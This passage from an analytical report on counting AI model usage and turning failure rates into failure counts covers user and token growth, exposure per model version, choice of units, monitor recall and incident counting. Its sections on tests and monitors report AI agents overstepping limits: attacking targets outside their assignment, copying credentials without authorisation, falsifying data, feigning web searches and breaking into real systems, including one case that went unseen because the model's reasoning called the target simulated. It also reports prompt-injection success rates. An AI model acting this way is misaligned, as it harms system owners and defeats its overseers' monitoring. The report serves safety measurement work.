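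The date of the first billion is uncertain too. IT之家 put OpenAI's announcement in July, while The News in Data found dates from 6 August to a mid-August count that OpenAI confirmed on 8 September. The doubling time depends heavily on which dates we choose:

- From 8 to 29 September, it is 2.6 months.
- From mid-August to 29 September, it is 5.6 months.
- From 31 July to 2 December, it is 15.5 months.

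The middle estimate is the most reasonable because it uses the date of the count for the start and the date of the first announcement for the end. But if the August figure was rounded from 1.05 billion users, the doubling time was 7.7 months.

Errors in a count affect its growth rate less if they stay proportional to it. If duplicate accounts always add 5%, the error cancels out when we divide a later count by an earlier one. If duplicates rose from 5% to 10% while the published count grew from 1.0 to 1.2 billion, the number of real people grew by about 15%, not 20%.

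Combining the counts of two products can make growth look faster than it is. After OpenAI began counting Codex and ChatGPT Work together, the total went from 6 million users on 12 July to over 9 million on 16 July, a doubling time of one week. 董 reported sevenfold growth in five months by comparing 8 million users of both products with fewer than 1 million users of Codex alone. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) then reported 20 million users for Codex alone in August, although the internal figure it also cited, obtained by CNBC, covered both kinds of agent.

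According to 字母榜, OpenAI also gave away extra use in those weeks by temporarily dropping the five-hour usage limit on three paid plans and resetting people's allowances at several of the milestones. Altman said on 14 July that use of the agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week. The number of users had risen from 5–6 million to about 8 million, or 1.3- to 1.6-fold, so use per person must have risen 1.6- to 1.9-fold. Some of that increase could disappear when the limits return, even if nobody leaves. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limit by 50% at about the same time, so differences between the two companies' growth in July partly reflect their promotions.

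Serving problems during a surge in use can reduce the number of tokens per request. OpenAI cut the maximum length of a Codex request from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens to cope with unexpected billing problems. On the longest tasks, token use would then have grown more slowly than the number of steps.

A percentage or multiple doesn't show how many users were added unless the starting number is known. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reported 137-fold growth in Codex use by non-developers. OpenAI put knowledge workers at about 20% of the 5 million weekly users in June, or 1 million people. If the 137-fold growth refers to roughly this group, it started with about 7,000 people. ChatGPT, by contrast, grew only 1.2-fold between August and September but added about 200 million users.

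Growth rates alone also don't show which of two rivals is gaining more users. According to 虎嗅, the data firm TickerTrends estimated that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August. At those rates, Codex would double in about 15 weeks and Claude Code in about 55. But if Claude Code started with four times as many users as Codex, both gained the same number.

Extending a line through two user counts can put a milestone much too early or much too late. ChatGPT grew from 700 million weekly users in early August 2025 to 800 million in early October. At that pace it would have reached a billion in the second half of January 2026, but it took until the summer. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*, citing The Information, reported at the end of July that ChatGPT was only then approaching a billion, seven months later than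 OpenAI had planned. The slower pace from October 2025 to February 2026 would have put 1.2 billion in February 2027, more than four months too late.

### Projecting a year ahead

Projections depend on which past growth we assume will continue. For Google's APIs, we can take the growth in any one quarter, repeat it for four quarters from October 2026, and compare the results. To forecast failures over the whole year, we also need all the tokens processed along the way:

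tokens over the year = current yearly rate × (f − 1) ÷ ln f

Here f is the growth factor for the year. The current rate of 32 billion tokens a minute equals 16.8 quadrillion tokens a year.

| Growth assumed | Rate per quarter | Tokens a minute in October 2027 | Tokens over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third to fourth quarter of 2025 | 43% | 133 billion | 37 quadrillion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 to first of 2026 | 60% | 210 billion | 50 quadrillion |
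| First to second quarter of 2026 | 38% | 114 billion | 34 quadrillion |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 45% | 143 billion | 39 quadrillion |
| The whole year | 46% on average | 146 billion | 40 quadrillion |

The highest rate for October 2027 is 1.8 times the lowest, and the highest total for the year is 1.5 times the lowest. Using today's rate for the whole year would give less than half of the total in most rows. Alphabet calculated growth of 40% for the latest quarter from unrounded numbers. Using that figure would give 123 billion tokens a minute instead of 143 billion.

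The choice of starting date matters much more for ChatGPT's users. If we measure growth up to 29 September 2026 from any of the dates between March 2025 and February 2026, we project 1.8 to 2.2 billion weekly users a year later. If we start from mid-August 2026, we project 5.3 billion, well over half of the world's population.

The method fails for OpenAI's agents. Users rose from 5 million in early June to 40 million in mid-October, and another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 11 billion, more than the number of people alive. Even without the merged count, a product newly opened to a large existing audience can grow this fast only until most interested people have tried it. For agents, a forecast one quarter ahead, revised with each new count, is more useful than a one-year forecast.

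## The use a single model version accumulates

Published counts usually cover a whole product, which may run several model versions at once and replace them every few weeks or months. A failure rate applies to one version, because new weights can change how often a model fails. So can a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions for every conversation) or a new filter that blocks harmful questions and answers. To turn a version's failure rate into a number of failures, we need to know how much that version alone was used.

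### How much rates change between versions

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic. The OpenAI team sampled about 1.3 million conversations that users had with four GPT-5 series versions between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader checked one answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows five of them.

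| Disallowed content, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rate of hateful answers more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then halved, then doubled. The four rates average about 27 per 100,000, more than double GPT-5's rate and a third below GPT-5.4's. Extremism had the largest relative rise, but 0.1 per 100,000 is at most one or two cases in a sample of this size.

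For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates also varied more during one version's time in use than between neighbouring versions, although the largest jumps came between versions. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a version. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational by default. Researchers studying a harm such as emotional reliance should count use before and after that date separately.

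Filters also affect how often users see harmful answers. The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without the product's filters. If a filter stops nine in ten harmful answers, users see them at a tenth of the measured rate, and the company can quickly change that fraction without changing the model's weights.

### Adding up a version's use

A version's exposure is the sum, over every day it is in service, of the product's traffic and the version's share of it:

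exposure of a version = sum over days of (traffic × version's share of traffic)

Suppose a chat product handles 4 billion messages a day. A new version gets 10% of them for one week, 60% for the next seven weeks, and 5% for another 30 weeks after a successor takes over. Its exposure is

4 billion × (7 × 0.10 + 49 × 0.60 + 210 × 0.05) = 162 billion messages

About three-quarters of that falls in the first eight weeks. Multiplying 4 billion by all 266 days would give 1,064 billion, more than six times the actual total. Providers rarely publish the shares, so outsiders usually have to assume them. OpenRouter publishes token counts for each model, but only for its own traffic.

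### Why the name of a model can mislead

Some model names point to different versions over time. According to Google's release notes, requests for "gemini-flash-latest" went to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May. A developer who counted failures under that name for the whole spring would have mixed two versions.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and published new safety results for the update. It did the same in October for two newer models (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). The Astra system card says that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released.

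Google redirects requests for some retired models. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices. A customer's records may still list the old name, so the new model's failures would count toward the old model's failure rate. From 15 December, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks. Token counts under Argon's name could then rise even if customers send the same requests.

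The model version can change in the middle of a ChatGPT conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved people's existing conversations to newer models. If a user slowly comes to share a delusion with the chatbot over such a conversation, we can't assign the harm to one version.

New versions often reach only some users at first. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on launch day and to paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A company can also give a new version to a random 1% of users to compare it with the old one. Attributing all traffic since launch to the new version would then overstate its use about a hundredfold during the test.

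A developer's usage totals may leave out use through cloud companies that resell its model, and those companies may keep a version running longer than the developer does. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in its API on 11 December 2026, but the version will stay available on Microsoft's cloud until 5 February 2027, according to an answer on a Microsoft support forum that may contain AI-generated text. Amazon's Bedrock service also sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models.

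### Gemini 4 Neon's first 16 days

Google has published a cumulative count for one recent version. It launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 with Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). By 4 December the model had processed 100 trillion API tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). The average is

100 trillion ÷ 16 days = 6.25 trillion tokens a day

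That is about 14% of the 46 trillion tokens a day that Google's APIs handled in late October. If API use has kept growing by 46% a quarter, Neon's share is closer to 12%. Neon's daily use in early December was probably above its average, because customers take time to switch. If use rose steadily from zero, it reached 12.5 trillion tokens a day by 4 December. The total excludes Neon's use in Google's own apps.

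At 10,000 tokens per request, 100 trillion tokens equal 10 billion requests. The average request lengths we used for Google's APIs, 5,400 to 20,000 tokens, give 5 to 19 billion requests.

Suppose Google knew of no case in which Neon had revealed one customer's data to another. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10 billion requests only if Google had checked every request. If it had checked a random one in 1,000, it would have 10 million trials and a limit of 3 in 10 million. Neon could then have failed in this way up to 3,000 times in 16 days without the checks finding a case.

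### Testing before release and a day of use

Before release, companies test a new version on far fewer inputs than customers later send it in a day. The table compares four sample sizes with Neon's traffic, which averaged 625 million requests a day at 10,000 tokens each. The first three come from tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published Astra's traffic, so the table uses Neon's only for scale.

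| Test | Runs | Time Neon takes to handle as many requests | Upper limit on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated hacking challenge | 500 | 0.07 seconds | 0.6% |
| Apollo Research, simulated research task | 10,000 | 1.4 seconds | 0.03% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | 54,218 | 7.5 seconds | 0.006% |
| OpenAI, public chats answered by GPT-5.4 | 100,000 | 14 seconds | 0.003% |

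One run can contain many requests. If each of the 54,218 coding tasks took 50 requests, the simulation covered 2.7 million requests, or about six minutes of Neon's traffic.

OpenAI's two tests use deployment simulation, in which testers take real past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. For Astra, OpenAI used coding tasks from its own staff and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses.

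OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). If OpenAI's staff gave the agents 100,000 such tasks a day, we would expect about 63 severe cases a day from Astra and 135 from Sol. With only 34 cases, chance alone means Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%.

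Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The upper limit on the rate of such flags is therefore one in 18,000 tasks, which would be five or six cases a day at the same volume.

The smaller tests put a model in situations that are likely to provoke a failure. The UK AI Security Institute told Astra to solve difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. These rates apply only to similar situations, so forecasting real attacks would also require knowing how often agents encounter them.

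A large simulation can still miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. If people held a billion conversations a day with the model, the catastrophe would happen about 100 times a day.

### How long versions last

The table shows how long some recent versions stayed in service. Start dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from the dates in their names, which can be slightly earlier than their release.

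| Version | Where | Start | End | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google's API | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's API | October 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's API | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
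| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's API | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 months |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |

The Claude dates come from *Model deprecations*, in which Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main API models.

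Most of a version's use probably falls in a period much shorter than the time it is available. GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's newest Sol model after seven weeks, according to release dates on the tracking site endoflife.date. Developers who don't update their software keep using the old version, so most of its use in its last months may come from neglected applications.

A model can have few users left by the time it is retired. On 29 January 2026, two weeks before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. That estimate is too low. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, each active on at least one day a week, so it must have averaged at least 114 million daily users. The number choosing GPT-4o each day was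 therefore between about 114,000 and 900,000.

A failure rate for the whole product would hide harms in such a small group. If 20% of the remaining GPT-4o users were emotionally dependent on the model, they would add only 0.02 percentage points to the share of all ChatGPT users with that problem.

A model's use doesn't always end when it is retired. Some business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 2026, and developers can still use it through the API. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has kept it available to paying subscribers.

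### Pooling evidence across versions

Since versions change so quickly, a company may want to combine the evidence from several of them. If it had checked 10 million requests to each of ten versions and found no failures, the upper limit would be 3 in 100 million for the pool instead of 3 in 10 million for one version. This limit holds for the newest version only if three things are true:

1. Neighbouring versions fail at similar rates.
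2. People use the versions in similar ways.
3. The company identifies failures by the same rule in every version.

Pooling is useful only if too little of the newest version's use has been checked to give a good limit by itself. Often a new version has plenty of use but too few checks. Google could reach the limit of 3 in 100 million for Neon alone by checking one request in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Before release there is no real use to check, so older versions are one of the few sources of evidence.

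The GPT-5 series gives some evidence that successive versions have similar rates. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates by simulation and compared the forecasts with the assumption that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. Across three updates and nine kinds of disallowed content, 14 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

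The strongest evidence against pooling use across versions is behaviour that older versions never showed, which could not have been found in any amount of their data. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, which GPT-5 had not done. GPT-5.4 still did this in about 35 of every 100,000 answers.

Known behaviours can also become much more or less common between model versions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In a later test built to tempt models into this, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In Apollo Research's task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

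Defenders of pooling can reply that old evidence still helps if we allow for such changes. Suppose the new version's rate is at most k times the old one's. After n checked requests to the old version without a failure, the upper limit for the new version is

k × 3/n

Checks on the new version alone give a better limit once their number exceeds n/k. If the company checked 10 million requests to the old version and k is 5, that takes 2 million checks, or about three days at Neon's average traffic with one request in 1,000 checked. A k of 5 would have covered every increase among the 27 changes except two in extremism. A k of 20 would have covered those too, but the old evidence would then be useful for less than a day.

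These values of k come from one company's models and from failures common enough to measure. Rarer failures could change by more.

Pooling also requires consistent measurement. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards because its policies, graders and test sets change. A company can keep its measurements consistent by using the same grader on samples from every version, as Williams and colleagues did. They also found that changes in what people asked mattered less than flaws in the simulation. Without those flaws, the largest error in forecasting GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

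We can't predict from small changes in use between similar models what happens when a new model can do something its predecessors could not. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected system by itself. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many such systems. A model that can't break into a system will have no recorded break-ins however much people use it, so data from GPT-5.6 and earlier versions should not count towards Astra's exposure for break-ins.

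## Which count fits which kind of failure

Once we know which model version a failure rate covers, we still have to choose what to count. The best unit is closest to a single chance for the failure to happen. The count should also stay the same when a company changes something that doesn't affect the failure, such as how much text its software sends with each request.

| Kind of failure | Best unit | Nearest public figure | What is missing |
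|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong or harmful answer | response | over 3 billion ChatGPT messages a day, August 2025 | a current total, counted in responses and split by model version |
| Harm that builds up in a person | person-week | 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | how many weeks the same people keep using it |
| A harmful action by an agent | consequential tool call | Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of sampled calls appeared irreversible | the total number of calls |
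| Help to a malicious user | attempt | failure rates per attack in tests | how many attempts people make, and how often each person tries again |
| A fault that hits everyone at once | model version, or month of service | release and retirement dates | a list of changes to system prompts and filters |
| A single catastrophe | year of operation | years since launch | enough comparable years |

### Why these units

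People usually rely on an answer as a whole, so the response is the natural unit for counting wrong or harmful answers. Counting by claim can give a different result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each one. The improvement therefore helps someone who looks up a single date but does very little for a patient who follows a whole treatment plan.

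Failures per response are a poor measure of harm that builds up in a person over time. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance with long simulated conversations, but scores them by the share of the model's messages that comply with its policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each message failed independently at that rate, a 20-message conversation would have a 62% chance of containing at least one that breaks the policy. The simulated users push the model on purpose, so this is not a forecast for ordinary use. Even an exact count of bad messages would not show how many people became dependent, so this kind of harm should be counted per person-week.

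Counting every tool call dilutes the rate of harmful actions with calls that could do no damage. Suppose an agent reads 90 files and changes 10 in each task, and one change in 1,000 destroys something. That is one failure per 10,000 calls. After an update, the agent reads 190 files before making the same 10 changes. The rate falls to one per 20,000 calls, although users lose just as much work.

Counting only irreversible calls would miss some harmful ones. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol found stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation. Someone could delete the copies afterwards, but the action was still harmful. Anthropic had Claude rate each sampled call from 1 to 10 for the harm that could follow if something went wrong. The number of calls above a chosen score would be a good count of consequential calls, but Anthropic published only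 average scores for groups of similar calls. OpenAI could probably produce such a count for GPT-6 Astra, because it monitors all of the model's customer traffic that uses tools.

When the failure is helping malicious users, the rate per message depends on how often those users ask for help. Suppose people make a million attempts a day to get help with a crime, among 4.4 billion messages, and the model helps in 1% of those attempts. That is 10,000 failures a day, or 2.3 per million messages. If the number of attempts doubles, so does the rate per message, although the model still helps in only 1% of attempts.

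Attackers can also try more than once. In OpenAI's tests, attacks that hid instructions in outside text succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against an earlier model. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 98% chance against the earlier model. OpenAI's test with attackers who adapt to the model's answers accounts for repeated attempts, because when attackers are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n.

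The number of requests a company blocks is a poor substitute for the number of attempts at misuse. OpenAI reported that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models. The increase reflects a more cautious filter, which also blocks some harmless requests, so it doesn't mean that attempts rose tenfold.

A fault that reaches everyone at once usually arrives with a new version. If a company has released ten versions without a serious shared fault, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one in the next release is

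1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

This limit doesn't improve if each version handles a trillion messages instead of a billion. GPT-5.1's use of its browser as a calculator is a mild example of a fault that appeared with one version. OpenAI did not find it when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's deployment. Some shared faults, such as an outage at a data provider, have nothing to do with a release, and a month of service is a better unit for those.

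For a single catastrophe, the unit should be a year of operation, because people decide how much risk to accept per year or per lifetime. A per-message rate can make this risk look negligible. At 4.4 billion messages a day, one catastrophe in 10 trillion messages means one about every six years.

The record is too short to measure such a rate. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and even if we treat every year as equally risky, four years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. Astra had been out for three months by early December, which gives a limit of 12 a year. To support a claim of fewer than one catastrophe per thousand years, we would need 3,000 years without one.

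An estimate therefore has to come from the steps that lead to a catastrophe, each with its own denominator. Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for a devastating attack, one in 100 gets past the safeguards, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to succeed. Then

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year

or one in a century. But the attackers who get past the safeguards may also be the most skilled. If one in 20 of them succeeded, the result would be 0.5 a year.

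### What one in a million means in each unit

The table applies the same rate, one failure per million units, to daily or weekly use. It uses the counts closest to November 2026. OpenAI's Adam Fry gave the ChatGPT user count in an interview on 2 November, as IT之家 reported. The image and voice figures come from ClawBeat's summary of the same interview.

| Unit | Use | Failures at one in a million | Uncertainty |
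|---|---|---|---|
| Person using ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | 1,200 people a week | 1,150 to 1,250 from rounding, fewer if many accounts are duplicates |
| Person using ChatGPT's voice mode | 250 million a week | 250 people a week | fewer if we leave out people who only dictate |
| Image made with ChatGPT | 1.5 billion a week | 1,500 a week | 1,450 to 1,550 from rounding |
| Message to ChatGPT | 4.4 billion a day | 4,400 a day | 3,000 to 6,000 |
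| ChatGPT turn that uses a tool | 960 million a day | 960 a day | 660 to 1,300 |
| Person using Codex or ChatGPT Work | 40 million a week | 40 people a week | what counts as use is unclear |
| AI Overview shown by Google | 6 billion a day | 6,000 a day | 2,000 to 9,000 |
| Request to Google's model APIs | 4.6 billion a day | 4,600 a day | 2,000 to 9,000, depending on the length of requests |
| Output token from Google's model APIs | 2.9 trillion a day | 2.9 million a day | 0.5 to 3 million |
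| Irreversible tool call through Anthropic's API | unknown | 0.08 a day if agents make 10 million calls, 8 if they make a billion | no published total |

A failure rate of "one in a million" can therefore mean 40 people a week or millions of errors a day. The rows also overlap, so we can't add them up. For example, a weekly user's voice conversation may include several messages and a tool call.

Duplicate accounts could affect the row for ChatGPT's users more than rounding does, even though that row looks the most precise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that a study by OpenAI acknowledges the problem. If there were 10% more accounts than people, the 1,200 would fall to about 1,090.

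### When a unit is not a chance to fail

The arithmetic behind the table assumes that every unit was an opportunity for the failure. Most messages are harmless, which lowers an average rate. We can correct for this if we know how many units were opportunities:

rate per opportunity = rate per unit ÷ share of units that are opportunities

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine once per million messages, and 0.5% of messages ask about a dose. The failure rate is 200 per million dosage questions. The forecast of 4,400 failures a day for the whole product holds as long as dosage questions stay at 0.5% of messages. If their share rises to 1%, failures double to 8,800 a day, even though the model and the number of messages have not changed. If a hospital puts the model into an app that handles only dosage questions, a forecast based on one failure per million messages is 200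 times too low.

Break-ins by Anthropic's models show how large the error can be. Among the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched, one run in 69 million gained unauthorised access to a real system. In a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its assigned targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. If a mistake exposed 1,000 similar runs to the internet, the rate per transcript would imply 0.00001 break-ins, while the simulation would imply 300 to 800. Anthropic cautions that results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems, but that uncertainty is tiny compared with the gap between the two forecasts.

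Test sets often overstate failure rates in ordinary use, because testers choose situations likely to provoke failures. GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of cases on OpenAI's difficult prompts, while OpenAI's forecast for ordinary chats was 0.07%. Multiplying the first rate by all of ChatGPT's messages would give about 74 times as many failures as the forecast implies.

### When failures are not independent

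Dependence between failures doesn't change the average number of failures, but it changes how much the number varies. If one message in a million fails independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 4,400, or 66. Nearly every day would have between 4,270 and 4,530 failures. Now suppose that failures come in batches of 1,000, for example because a trick for getting around the safeguards spreads on social media. The standard deviation becomes

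√(4,400 × 1,000) = about 2,100

The count could then easily be 300 one day and 8,500 another. A company that staffed its response team for 4,400 cases a day would often have far too few people.

Dependence also weakens the evidence from a test. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which dependence reduces the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of units from each group, such as the conversations of one user. The correlation ρ is 0 if units in a group are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Suppose a company checks 100,000 conversations from 20,000 users, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the sample gives as much information as about 33,000 independent conversations. If the company finds no failures, the upper limit on the rate is 9 per 100,000, compared with 3 per 100,000 if all the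 conversations were independent.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, and in each one a configuration mistake had left internet access open. For estimating how often a partner will make such a mistake, the four incidents and seven runs may count as only one event. A single event is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same amount of work. If Anthropic has fixed the cause, all seven runs may be of little use for forecasting next year.

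### When nobody notices a failure

A company can count only the failures it finds, and some of those are false alarms:

true failures = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the company flags. OpenAI measured the recall of a monitor that checks its staff's coding agents. It classed 97.6% of 21 clearly severe transcripts as severe, and 69% of 63 borderline ones. If real cases have the same mix of clear and borderline cases, recall is about 76%, so the true number of failures is about 1.3 times the number flagged, before correcting for false alarms.

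The monitor's recall is worse for new kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of severe cases as severe or one level lower, but it rated fewer than half as severe. Staff mainly review cases with the two highest ratings, so they could see fewer than half of the failures of a new kind.

Anthropic's first search missed one of the seven runs because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company later tried new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, which worried Anthropic most, because that reasoning described the target as simulated. The share of failures found may therefore be lowest for some of the worst kinds.

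According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding traffic at less than 0.1%, mainly in custom or local setups. This would hardly matter if failures were equally common everywhere, but if they were 100 times as common in unmonitored traffic, a 0.1% share would account for about 9% of all failures.

False alarms have the opposite effect. They matter most when failures are rare, because even a monitor that is rarely wrong can then flag more harmless responses than harmful ones.

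A sample can also be too small to contain the failure. OpenAI has estimated rates of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic from at least 200,000 conversations per model, but a sample of 200,000 would usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

A monitor with a fixed list of categories can miss failures nobody thought to list. OpenAI looks for these by having AI models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then judge whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change.

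### Failure rates from real traffic

In 2025 and 2026, providers published some failure rates based on real use instead of difficult test questions. In October 2025, OpenAI published mental-health figures as shares of both weekly users and messages. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour per answer in conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The OpenAI rates in the table below are forecasts from deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real past conversations.

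| Model and date | Failure | Rate per 100,000 | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | harassment | 47 | responses, in conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | harassment | 56 | responses, in conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | severe misbehaviour by a coding agent | 10 | final turns of coding tasks from OpenAI's staff |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | harassment | 8.6 | responses, in text-only conversations from GPT-5.5 |
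| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | disallowed sexual content | 70 | the same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | disallowed responses about mental health | 20 | the same |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | getting around a restriction | under 10 | completions that Anthropic's monitors checked |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | clear dishonesty | under 0.2 | the same |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy. The last two rows come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview.

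The denominators cover less usage than they seem to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI counted only conversations from users who let it train on their data, and left out any that contained images or other media. At its harassment rate, Sol would produce about 380,000 violations a day if it answered all 4.4 billion daily ChatGPT messages. But other models answer many of those messages, and filters stop some of the bad responses. For a proper forecast, OpenAI would have to publish Sol's share of messages and the share of bad responses that its filters stop.

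A rate can also change because the measurement method changed. Harassment appears to have fallen by 85% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 56 to 8.6 per 100,000. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the same method, it found no significant change. It also warned that its simulation had changed too much since April for a fair comparison with the earlier estimates. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the method. Applied to all ChatGPT messages, the April rate would give 2.5 million violations a day, more than six times as many as the July rate.

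The same problem affects the rates for coding agents. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 10 per 100,000, and OpenAI later reported 135 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company had changed its severity ratings in between. When OpenAI ran both models on the same tasks, Sol misbehaved severely more often than GPT-5.5, so there was a real increase, though probably not a 13-fold one.

OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 rewrite responses to its own past conversations and comparing the resulting failure rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour. Both are smaller than the factor of two between our lowest and highest estimates of ChatGPT's daily messages, so for the more common failures, the count of use is less certain than the failure rate.

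Anthropic instead reports rates per completion, which is the output a model writes for one request. An agent may write dozens of completions in a single task. If each task took 50 completions and no task contained more than one dishonest completion, a rate of just under two dishonest completions per million would mean that almost one task in 10,000 was affected. We can't compare Anthropic's rates with OpenAI's rates per final turn without knowing how many completions a turn contains.

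### The case for simply counting incidents

When denominators are this poor, it can be reasonable to count incidents instead of calculating rates. Anthropic did this when it reported four break-ins by its models. A rate could have been one in 23,500 runs or one in 69 million, depending on the denominator, and the second makes a serious event look negligible. The rate also makes no difference to the people harmed. One break-in is enough to show that a model can do it, and investigators can trace its cause without knowing how many other runs went well.

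But the number of incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July. It added a fourth, from January, only after coming across transcripts in August that its first search had missed. Counting incidents avoids having to choose a denominator, but it can still miss failures.

Raw incident counts also rise with use. Suppose reported incidents triple in a year. The rate per weekly ChatGPT user would double, because the number of those users grew 1.5-fold, while the rate per Google API token would fall by about a third, because token use grew 4.6-fold.

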